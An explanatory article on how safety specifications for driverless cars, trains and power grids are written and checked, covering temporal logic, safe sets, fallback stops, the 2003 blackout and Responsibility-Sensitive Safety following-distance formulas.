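# Defining and checking safety specifications for autonomous decision-making in transport and energy

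## What a safety specification is

A safety specification is a precise statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable, given stated assumptions about its surroundings. Engineers write specifications for systems that act without waiting for a person, such as driverless cars, computers that brake trains, aircraft flight software, and the electronics that connect solar farms to the power grid. A specification can be as short as a speed limit or, like the requirements for a railway signalling system, fill volumes. Designers need it to know what to build, and regulators need it as a definite standard to test against.

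The more mathematical way of writing these statements comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science developed to prove programs and digital circuits correct. In *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues review the use of these methods in driving. They point out that most traffic rules exist only in natural language, in laws and driving manuals that differ from place to place. They found no consensus on how, or how far, an automated vehicle should follow the complex rules.

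### The rule and what surrounds it

For a train approaching a red signal at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), the specification is that the train never passes the signal. Engineers write that rule in terms of a model of the world, a simplified description that here contains the train's position, speed and braking strength. If the model has no variable for a fallen tree, no rule based on it can mention one. The environment assumptions are the conditions the specification depends on, for instance that the rails give enough grip for the train to slow by at least 0.8 metres per second every second. The controller chooses actions, and here it is an on-board computer that applies the brakes.

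A train's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. At the assumed rate, this is 1,000 metres, so the controller starts braking that far from the signal. If wet leaves on the rails reduce the braking rate to 0.5 metres per second squared, the train needs 1,600 metres to stop and runs 600 metres past the signal.

The train's full specification is the conditional "if the assumptions hold, the train stops in time." In logic, a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true, so the train on wet leaves, where the assumptions don't hold, complies even if it fails to stop in time. Specifications for driving often have the same form. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a set of contracts for vehicle software under which traffic is free of collisions, provided that every road user keeps to the contracts. They also report that researchers have put the assumptions of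 Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving distances, into this "if, then" form.

Engineers therefore have to check two things. Verification is checking that the system meets the specification as written. Here, that means checking that the computer always brakes early enough if the train loses 0.8 metres per second each second. Validation is checking that the specification expresses what people need, which here includes measuring the grip on the line in autumn. Even flawless verification does not make up for poor validation. Verification can be a mathematical proof, because the rule and a description of the system are both on paper, but validation needs more than proof because it compares the specification with the world and with what people want.

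A specification failure is harm or disruption that a perfect implementation of the written rules would still have allowed. The test is whether the harm could still have happened if the software had no bugs and every sensor and brake performed as documented. The accident with the train on wet leaves could still have happened. If the computer had instead started braking 300 metres late because of a programming error, correct software would have prevented the accident, so it would be an implementation fault.

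Whether an incident counts as a specification failure depends on which text is treated as the specification. If the rule is only "trains shall not pass red signals", no overrun can be a specification failure, because perfect compliance would prevent every overrun. But engineers can't build a train from that sentence alone, so it is more informative to judge the incident against the most detailed rule they actually built to, including its assumptions. Learned systems are harder to classify because nobody wrote down most of what a neural network does, so incidents can be judged only against whatever written requirements surround the network.

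### Always, eventually and until

Formal methods divide requirements into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is a safety property, and "the car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. A few seconds of video can prove that a car hit a pedestrian, but no recording can prove that a car will never arrive, since it might still arrive after the recording ends. Adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, solves this problem because a missed deadline can be observed. A specification usually needs both kinds of property, because a car that never leaves its garage would satisfy the safety property but be useless.

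In formal methods, "safety specification" often means only a requirement that something bad never happens, and the bad thing need not be dangerous. Mehdipour and colleagues note that "Stay in lane for all times" qualifies, although changing lanes is often acceptable. Engineers also use the phrase more broadly for the whole statement of acceptable behaviour, including deadlines, and rules for trains and grids generally need this broader sense.

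Temporal logic is a formal language for statements of this sort. Its main operators are "always" (written G, for globally), "eventually" (F, for future) and "until" (U). Mehdipour and colleagues give this example in linear temporal logic, the simplest common version:

G (pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on sidewalk))

In words, the rule is that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. This works as an illustration, but read literally it has two odd consequences. First, "until" requires the second event to happen. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the timed version as the second condition holding at some time in the interval, with the first holding up to then. So if the pedestrian never leaves the road, the car breaks the rule however well it behaves.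 Second, a car that has stopped is no longer slowing down, so it breaks the rule by stopping before the pedestrian is across, unless "slow down" is defined to include standing still. Verification would enforce both consequences, so finding them is a job for validation.

Linear temporal logic specifies the order of events but not the time between them. Timed versions attach a time interval to each operator. For example, "slow down U[0,5] stop" means that the car slows down until it stops, which must happen within five seconds.

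### Signal temporal logic and its margin

Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), STL adds formulas over continuous signals, such as speed or voltage, with time limits given as explicit numbers. Mehdipour and colleagues found it to be the preferred logic for expressing rules of the road.

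Suppose a car must keep to 50 km/h, which is about 13.9 metres per second, for the next ten seconds. In STL:

G[0,10] (v ≤ 13.9)

The formula is either true or false of a given drive, but STL also provides a number, called robustness, which is easier to think of as a margin. At any instant, the margin is the limit minus the speed. Here are six readings from an imaginary drive.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Margin (m/s) |
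|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 1.9 |

*Guided by Stars* (2025) gives the margin of an "always" rule as the smallest margin at any moment in the interval, and that of an "eventually" rule as the largest. The drive above therefore scores 0.5. If the car had reached 14.4 at its fastest, it would have broken the rule and scored −0.5. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a software tool for computing these margins, explains the score as how far the signal would have to change for the rule to switch between kept and broken.

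A single score for ten seconds of driving records only the worst instant, not how long a violation lasted. A car that exceeds the limit by half a metre per second for a moment gets the same −0.5 as one that does so throughout. The score can also miss violations between samples. *RTAMT* notes that when time comes in steps, the tool evaluates the rule only at the sampled instants. With the readings in the table, a car that can gain or lose 1 metre per second each second could have reached 14.1 metres per second between the second and fourth seconds and still scored 0.5.

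*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the margin for two conditions joined by "and" as the smaller of their two margins, and for "or" as the larger. If one condition concerns speed and the other a gap in metres, this means comparing metres per second with metres. Somebody then has to make a safety judgement about how much speed is worth how much gap, even if it looks like a choice of units.

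A monitor can report a breach of the ten-second rule as soon as it happens, but it cannot confirm compliance until the ten seconds are over. For this reason, *RTAMT* recommends monitoring a running system with rules about the past, such as "speed has stayed under the limit for the last ten seconds".

### The quantities of a power grid

STL is not specific to vehicles. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) applies it to a converter between alternating and direct current. However, rules for a grid need some terms of their own.

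Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) define a stable electricity supply as one at the scheduled frequency and voltage in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*. Most grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Frequency is the number of full cycles per second, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. On most grids, large rotating generators still set the frequency. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so operators can tell from it at a glance whether supply matches demand. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place and can be too high in one district while it is normal in the next.

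Active power, measured in watts, does work such as heating a room or turning a motor. Reactive power, measured in vars, flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of cables, motors and transformers, and does no net work. It largely determines voltage. Feeding reactive power into the grid at some point raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power also uses some of a line's capacity. The load on a line is the square root of the sum of the squares of active and reactive power, so a line carrying 80 megawatts of active power and 60 megavars of reactive power has a load of 100 megavolt-amperes. If the line is rated to carry at most 100 megavolt-amperes, it is full, although it supplies customers with only 80 megawatts of active power.

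Line ratings exist because current heats metal, and an overhead line that gets too hot sags towards the ground. Heating takes time, so a line can often exceed its long-term rating for some minutes. Suppose an engineer writes that whenever the load exceeds 100, it must return to 100 or below within 15 minutes:

G (load > 100 → F[0,15] load ≤ 100)

A load that stays at 120 all day, except for a one-second dip to 100 every 14 minutes, satisfies this rule, but the line still overheats. By the test given earlier, this is a specification failure, even though most people would approve the formula on a first reading. Grid operators must also stay within their limits after the loss of any single component, a requirement known as the N-1 criterion.

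### Where an automated vehicle may drive

For road vehicles, many of the environment assumptions make up the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which uses the definition in the engineering standard SAE J3016, includes limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A draft global regulation would require manufacturers to describe the domain, including road types, speed limits, lighting and the other road users to expect, according to the law firm Sidley. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. One of the legal texts, a regulation on vehicle approval, is still a draft. A United Nations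 notice (2026) dated 30 July gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the text fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The domain can shrink after a vehicle is in service. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and a separate incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles the next day. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it sold them but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Freeways are easy to include in a domain or remove from it, but construction zones are harder because they can appear overnight on a road that was inside the domain the day before, and they also occur on city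 streets.

### Where machines decide today

Driverless taxis choose their own speed and path, partly with learned software, and no person approves each manoeuvre. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Train protection also acts alone, but it is ordinary automatic control with no learned software. The equipment compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and brakes if the driver does not. Most inverters, which turn direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, also act alone and without learned software. An inverter adjusts its output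 in a fraction of a second and disconnects itself if voltage or frequency stays outside set limits for too long, and no human operator could approve these actions in time.

Generative AI in grid control rooms is mostly advisory. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot at California's grid operator in which a language model helps check maintenance requests, while operators make the final decision. At PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, said in October, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." The national laboratories take a similar view. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is a co-pilot for operators that researchers have tested on standard grid models, and Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists extreme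 cases missing from an AI system's training among the obstacles to adoption. Advice can still strongly influence decisions if nobody can check it. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. The industry is also preparing for AI that does more than advise. The research institute EPRI has begun work on a shared risk framework that includes levels of autonomy, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

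## Why a safe action is hard to define

A driverless taxi or a solar inverter chooses a new action many times a second, so its specification has to define which actions are acceptable. But most safety limits, such as "do not touch the wall" or "keep the frequency within half a hertz of normal", restrict the state of a system rather than its actions, and an action can lead to a breach seconds later or, on a power grid, an hour later.

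### Past the point of no return

A car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance, by the formula used earlier for the train, is 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If it brakes fully from 41 metres away, it stops a metre short, but from 39 metres away it hits the wall at about 3 metres per second. If the only rule is that the car must not touch the wall, then at 39 metres it has not yet broken the rule but already has no safe action left.

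Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave such situations their name. In an inevitable collision state, a collision eventually occurs whatever path the vehicle follows. The safe set leaves these states out. It contains only the states from which some sequence of actions keeps every safety limit satisfied from then on. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) works through the same braking problem for a robot. If p is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and b the strongest possible braking, the limit itself is only p ≥ 0, but the safe set requires

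p ≥ v² / (2b)

A safe action is one that keeps the system inside the safe set. Suppose the car's controller makes a decision every tenth of a second. At 43 metres, holding its speed until the next decision brings the car to 41 metres, which is still in the safe set, so the action is safe. At 41 metres, holding the same speed brings the car to 39 metres, which is outside the safe set, so the action is unsafe.

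The boundary between safe and unsafe states also depends on assumptions about the environment, as the train's stopping distance did. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* models disturbances and other road users as an opponent that can react to the controller's choices but cannot foresee them. A state is safe only if the controller can stay within the limits against every such opponent.

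The term "safe set" has a second meaning. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use it for all states in which frequency and voltage are currently within limits. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it the same way, but warns that from some of those states every permitted action eventually leads to a violation.

For a car braking toward a wall, one line of algebra gives the safe set, the states from which the car can still avoid a collision. The set is harder to compute for real vehicles, which can also swerve and face moving obstacles. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020) states that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a collision is already unavoidable from a given state. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially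 with the number of variables. With 100 possible values for each variable, position and speed give 10,000 combinations, and six variables give a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains neural networks to approximate the set for systems with up to 13 variables. At that size there is no exact set to compare the approximations with, so the evidence for them comes from simulated runs rather than proof.

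Power grids have points of no return too. During a short circuit near a power station, the generator cannot deliver its power, but the turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up. If circuit breakers isolate the fault soon enough, the generator settles back into step with the grid. The longest the fault can last while still allowing this recovery is the critical clearing time. Mešter (2026), in *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability*, calculates it for a 500-megawatt generator as 206 milliseconds at 80% of rated load, 180 at full load and 154 at 120%. In a further calculation, the protection equipment takes 80 milliseconds to isolate a fault. This is too slow once the load reaches 1.61 times its starting value, but the generator can run steadily up to 2.11 times. Between those two loads, the generator appears to work normally, but a nearby short circuit would throw it out of step.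 These figures come from a simplified model of one generator connected to a very large grid, and Mešter's results for networks with many generators are less exact.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found that after a major line failed at 15:05, the loads on the utility FirstEnergy's other key lines were still within their normal ratings. But the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, which requires that it be able to survive any one further failure. By 15:46, the only action that might have prevented the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrollable cascade began at 16:06.

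### No fallback works everywhere

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes safety filters that avoid computing the whole safe set. They approve an action only if a backup plan exists that would bring the system to a small region known to be safe. For a road vehicle, the obvious choice of region is standing still. A stationary car is always safe in the wall example, but only because the only rule there is about the car hitting something.

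An automated vehicle falls back to a stopped state, which the engineering standard SAE J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this state is only the least risky one available at the time and is not necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including flash ice, a failed sensor and a lost radio connection. The stop can be long, because European Union rules let the vehicle move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

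In 2022 a driverless car operated by Cruise met a fire engine in San Francisco and stopped. Cruise said the car had "correctly yielded", according to Newshub's *Driverless vehicle in the US blocks fire truck responding to emergency* (2022). The fire engine could not get past for about 25 seconds, probably until a garbage truck moved. According to a filing to the state regulator, the incident slowed the response to a fire that caused injuries. If the company's account is right, this was a specification failure, because the car did what its rules required.

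The problem has continued since Cruise's taxi service ended. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes a driverless car that stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. In Dallas, an empty Waymo partly blocked the way to a burning apartment building until a deputy constable drove it clear (Firehouse, *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion*). In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers about a pattern of such cases. The letter described the inability to respond properly as a functional insufficiency, an engineering term for a shortcoming in a system's specification or capability rather than a broken part (Axios, *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026).

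One remedy is to rank the places where a vehicle might stop. Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre on law and technology, published a proposed ranking that runs from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot. But a car with failed steering may not be able to reach the parking lot. A car that has pulled over can also be in the way. Tandon and colleagues report that several cars pulled over during a storm in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

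Adding the rule "never block an emergency vehicle" leaves fewer actions that count as safe. In a narrow street, with a garbage truck ahead and a fire engine behind, there may be no action that satisfies every rule, in which case the specification must set which rule takes priority. Other vehicles need different fallbacks. A train with a fire on board should usually leave a tunnel before it stops, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

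On the grid, the usual fallback is disconnection. Protective relays disconnect a generator when conditions threaten to damage it. This protects the generator, but the grid loses the active power and voltage support it was providing, often when both are scarce. At 13:31 on the day of the 2003 blackout, a 597-megawatt generating unit called Eastlake 5 shut down automatically. Investigators later simulated the grid as it was after a line failed at 15:05 and found that some further failures would have pushed other lines above their emergency ratings. Those overloads did not occur in the simulation with Eastlake 5 running. The investigators attributed the blackout mainly to computer failures and to lines touching trees, and did not conclude that the loss of Eastlake 5 started it.

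Keeping a generator connected to the grid whatever happens is no better than disconnecting it, because a wrecked generator cannot supply anyone for months. The same problem applies to equipment that draws power. In Britain in 2019, trains shut themselves down after a dip in grid frequency, stranding their passengers.

### Words left open on purpose

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures self-driving vehicles against "careful and competent human drivers". American transmission tariffs require "good utility practice", which means a range of generally accepted methods rather than the single best one. Lawmakers leave such terms open because they cannot list every circumstance in advance, and a court can later judge each case on its facts. Kröger and Brettin see a similar openness in the words "safety" and "risk", which they call "open signifiers" because people with different interests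 can agree on the words while understanding them differently. This openness helps to get a law passed, but an engineer has to choose one meaning to program into the system.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) considers legal duties such as obeying speed limits largely testable, and courtesy and predictability harder to specify. But even a plain word like "accelerates" can need a numerical limit. Suppose a driver must not accelerate while being overtaken. Mehdipour and colleagues describe how researchers turn "accelerates" into "accelerates by more than a set limit". If the limit is 0.5 metres per second squared, a car can accelerate at 0.4 for ten seconds, gain about 14 km/h, and comply with the numerical rule, though most people would say it broke the original one.

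A formal definition of careful driving has the advantage that anyone can check it before an accident and get the same answer. Regulators sometimes have to use one. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the performance standards it is developing for automated vehicles have to meet the strict objectivity requirements of US vehicle safety law. A rule that only told vehicles to drive carefully would probably not meet them.

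A formal version of a safety judgement loses sensitivity to circumstances. A line rating replaces the judgement "not too hot" with a number, but how hot a line gets depends partly on the wind. FirstEnergy calculated many of its summer emergency ratings for air at 32°C and a wind of 1.9 metres per second. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout the air was at 31°C, but the wind in parts of the Akron area was between 0 and 0.6 metres per second. An engineer judging the lines that day could have allowed for the still air, but the ratings were fixed. They were therefore higher than the weather justified, although this did not cause the first line failures, which happened because trees had grown too tall.

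A compromise is to treat the formula as a minimum and keep the open-ended duty on top of it. Courts can then still find fault with a car that passed every formal check, so developers cannot know in advance that they have complied.

### From pixels to pedestrians

The rule about slowing down for pedestrians, quoted earlier from Mehdipour and colleagues, treats "pedestrian on road" as either true or false, but a camera supplies only numbers. An image with two million pixels and three colours per pixel is a list of six million brightness values, and nobody has written a formula that picks out the lists that show a pedestrian. Developers instead train a neural network on images that people have labelled. Those labels are the closest thing to a definition of a pedestrian, and they include the labellers' decisions about unclear cases such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle.

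Seshia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed ways around this problem in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). One is to write the requirement for the whole vehicle, such as that the car always keeps a minimum distance from every person. Engineers know where the people are on a test track or in a simulator, so they can check this rule without mentioning pixels. They can then work out what the network must detect, and at what distance. If half a second passes before the brakes respond, the car from the wall example travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and needs 50 metres in all to stop, so the network must detect anyone in its path at least 50 metres away. Missing a person at 100 metres does no harm if the next detection succeeds.

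Researchers can also specify properties that don't require defining a pedestrian. One is robustness, which means that tiny changes to an image do not change the network's output. This property can be stated exactly and, for some networks, proved. But a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is also perfectly robust. In 2018, Dokhanchi and colleagues proposed a temporal logic for checking consistency over time, such as whether an object classified as a cyclist with high confidence keeps that label in later video frames. This catches flickering detections, but not a mistake the network makes consistently.

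Later work includes perception errors in the model. In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an experimental system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. In their model, they replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network made each kind of error on test images, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The result depends on the assumption that the network makes errors at the same rates in service.

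All of these methods still need somebody to decide what each test image shows. This is fairly easy for a pedestrian but harder for an "active emergency scene", which is not a single object. NHTSA gives flares, smoke and traffic cones as examples of things driverless cars have failed to recognise. Tandon and colleagues add that a police officer's hand signals can overrule a traffic light, so the car would have to recognise both the person and their authority.

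Grid rules also refer to facts that no instrument measures directly. Grid operators work out voltages and flows with a state estimator, software that fits a model of the network to the available measurements. On the day of the 2003 blackout, a line in southern Ohio failed at 14:02, but the model used by MISO, the regional coordinator, still listed it as in service. The measurements did not fit the model, and the software could not find a solution. Together with an earlier fault and a forgotten setting, this left MISO effectively unable to test for dangerous single failures from 12:15 until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. MISO therefore could not tell whether the grid met the N-1 criterion, although the criterion itself was sound.

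### Safe apart, unsafe together

Two cars are driving towards each other on a single-lane road at 20 metres per second, 60 metres apart. Each needs 40 metres to stop. If the software in each car treats the other as a stationary obstacle, both calculate a margin of 20 metres and do not brake yet. Together they need 80 metres, so they will collide unless one can leave the road. The fault is in the assumption about the environment, so correct braking software in both cars would not remove it.

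*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much one party restricts a road user's safe actions. It compares the range of collision-free actions the road user has left with the range that would have remained if the other party had behaved as expected. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and reduces that range from 100 units to 40, it scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the pedestrian has no collision-free action left. Two cars passing a cyclist on either side might each take away half of the cyclist's options, which is tolerable for one car but not for both at once.

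Fallback actions can also cause problems when many vehicles take them at once. Tandon and colleagues report that about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, close together in the traffic lanes of narrow streets. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during a later power cut in the city, and suggests that such gridlock is hard to clear if the system treats each vehicle as independent. A limit on how many cars may stop in one street would have to apply to the whole fleet, because no car can satisfy it alone.

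On a grid, equipment can interact without exchanging messages. Suppose ten 200-megawatt solar farms are set to disconnect at the same voltage, and the grid can cover a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts. Losing any one farm is harmless, but a disturbance that reaches all ten removes 2,000 megawatts. The N-1 criterion does not cover this if planners count each farm as a separate component. Generators disconnecting one after another contributed to the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

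One disconnection can also lead to another. In Ohio in 2003, three major lines touched trees and switched off, as they should after a short circuit. The first was carrying 44% of its emergency rating. Each loss moved power onto the remaining lines, and the next two were carrying 88% and 93% of their ratings when they switched off. Later in the cascade, relays disconnected lines and generators to protect them from damage, and each disconnection put more load on the equipment still running.

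### The car that never moves

The car that never leaves its garage has a stopping distance of zero, so it always stays inside the safe set of the wall example. Similarly, a grid operator can remove every overload by cutting off every customer. The 1,500 megawatts of demand that operators would have had to cut in Ohio in 2003 was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total.

A specification that also requires service, such as finishing a trip or supplying customers, has to balance that service against safety. Shinde and colleagues list safety, legal compliance, comfort and efficiency as simultaneous requirements, and count completing the journey without unnecessary fallbacks as part of efficiency. They consider efficiency the least well specified of the four in academic work. If developers put safety first by telling a car to minimize the chance of a collision, it stays parked, because every trip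 adds some risk. Developers therefore have to state how much risk is acceptable, or which events the car may ignore.

The choice of events that a car must be able to handle can matter more than the braking formula. If the car must always be able to stop for a person at the kerb who might step out at any moment, it can travel at no more than about 7 metres per second (25 km/h) when it is 5 metres away, even if it reacts instantly and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre, the limit is about 3 metres per second (11 km/h), and it keeps falling as the car gets closer. A car that followed this rule would slow almost to a standstill beside everyone on the pavement. Human drivers pass at 50 km/h because they expect most people to stay where they are. A specification that includes this expectation allows the car to provide a useful service, but the car can then hit someone who steps out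 unexpectedly and still comply with the specification.

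## Safe distances and reference drivers

A driving computer can only use an expectation about other people, such as "most pedestrians stay on the pavement", once somebody has turned it into numbers. The best-known attempt to do this for whole traffic situations is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) by researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and that it makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours drive into it. The paper presents RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in civil law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

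"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes rules whose safety can be proved, because test mileage is weak evidence. It estimates that a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes at most one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

### The distance behind another car

The central formula gives the gap a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes the worst timing, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars.

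During its response time ρ, the rear car keeps accelerating at up to a. It covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, so it needs at most (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) to stop. Meanwhile the front car brakes at up to b_f and stops after v_f² / (2b_f). The gap has to cover the difference between the two distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

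If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the response time is 1 second. The rear car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 21.5 metres before it brakes and 66.1 metres while braking from 23 metres per second. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 62.6 metres, or just over three seconds of driving at the initial speed.

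The result depends heavily on the values. The table keeps both speeds at 20 and the acceleration at 3.

| Case | Response time (s) | Rear braking (m/s²) | Front braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 | 4 | 8 | 62.6 |
| Faster response | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 43.2 |
| Front car stops instantly | 1 | 4 | no limit | 87.6 |
| Slippery road | 1 | 2 | 4 | 103.8 |
| Only the rear car on a slippery patch | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128.8 |

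A car programmed with the dry-road values still keeps 62.6 metres from the car in front on the slippery road. If the front car brakes fully, the rear car hits it at about 13 metres per second (46 km/h), despite complying with its specification. This is the same kind of specification failure as the train on wet leaves.

Simpler rules contain the same assumptions without stating them. The 2021 text of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, required a following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, according to the copy on the legal site Lexploria. That is a time gap of 1.6 seconds. The RSS formula gives the same distance if the rear car takes 1.6 seconds to respond, does not accelerate during that time, and then brakes as hard as the front car. With the values from the example, RSS would require about 49 metres at that speed.

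### The proper response

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the formula requires, and both cars must then follow a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, then must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not set off. The only requirement on the front car is that it brake no harder than b_f.

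The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts with a safe gap between the cars. Before they can touch, the gap must shrink to the safe distance, which is exactly long enough for the rear car to respond late, brake gently and still stop in time. So the dangerous episode ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped behind the front car. Any later episode also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies. The proper response is in effect a backup plan that keeps the car inside the safe set, provided the front car stays within its limit.

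RSS has a second formula for the sideways distance between cars. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then straighten out. A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close in both directions, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was already ahead of the other in the same lane and the gap shrinks, the rear car must brake. If the cars were in neighbouring lanes and one moves across, the sideways movement must stop. Further rules cover right of way and places with limited visibility, and another requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another accident.

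Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove from these definitions that if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, no cars collide. They call this "utopia". The proof treats cars in pairs, so a car's computer can work out the limit that each neighbour places on the car's acceleration and obey the strictest, without solving the whole traffic scene at once.

The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional. If the front car brakes at 9 metres per second squared when the formula assumed 8, the proof no longer applies. Raising the assumed value covers more cases but lengthens the gap, up to the 87.6 metres in the table, which assumes that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should choose the values because these determine what one driver may assume about another.

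### Errors in the definitions

In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) at the University of Pennsylvania rewrote the rules for a straight road in notation precise enough for a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. They found several problems while doing so.

The most serious problem is delay. The original definition of a safe distance uses the exact current speed of every car, but a real car detects its surroundings slightly late. If the front car has been braking at 8 metres per second squared for half a second, it has slowed from 20 to 16 metres per second. A rear car still using the old speed calculates a required gap of 62.6 metres, but the formula gives 71.6 metres for the current speed. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars using outdated readings can crash while following the rules.

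One fix is to count the sensing delay as part of the response time. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, measure the response time from sensor input to control output. They study cars that send some of their computing to a nearby server over a radio link, which makes the response slower and less predictable. The car checks whether the gap is long enough for the longer, remote response time. If it isn't, the car prepares to switch back to its own computer, and it switches as soon as the gap is also too short for the local response time plus the switching time. This method handles a known delay, but not errors in the measured speeds and positions.

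The wording of the original proper response was also stricter than intended. A rear car programmed to follow it literally could never move forward again after stopping in a dangerous situation, whereas the proof in the RSS paper lets a stopped car set off once the gap is safe.

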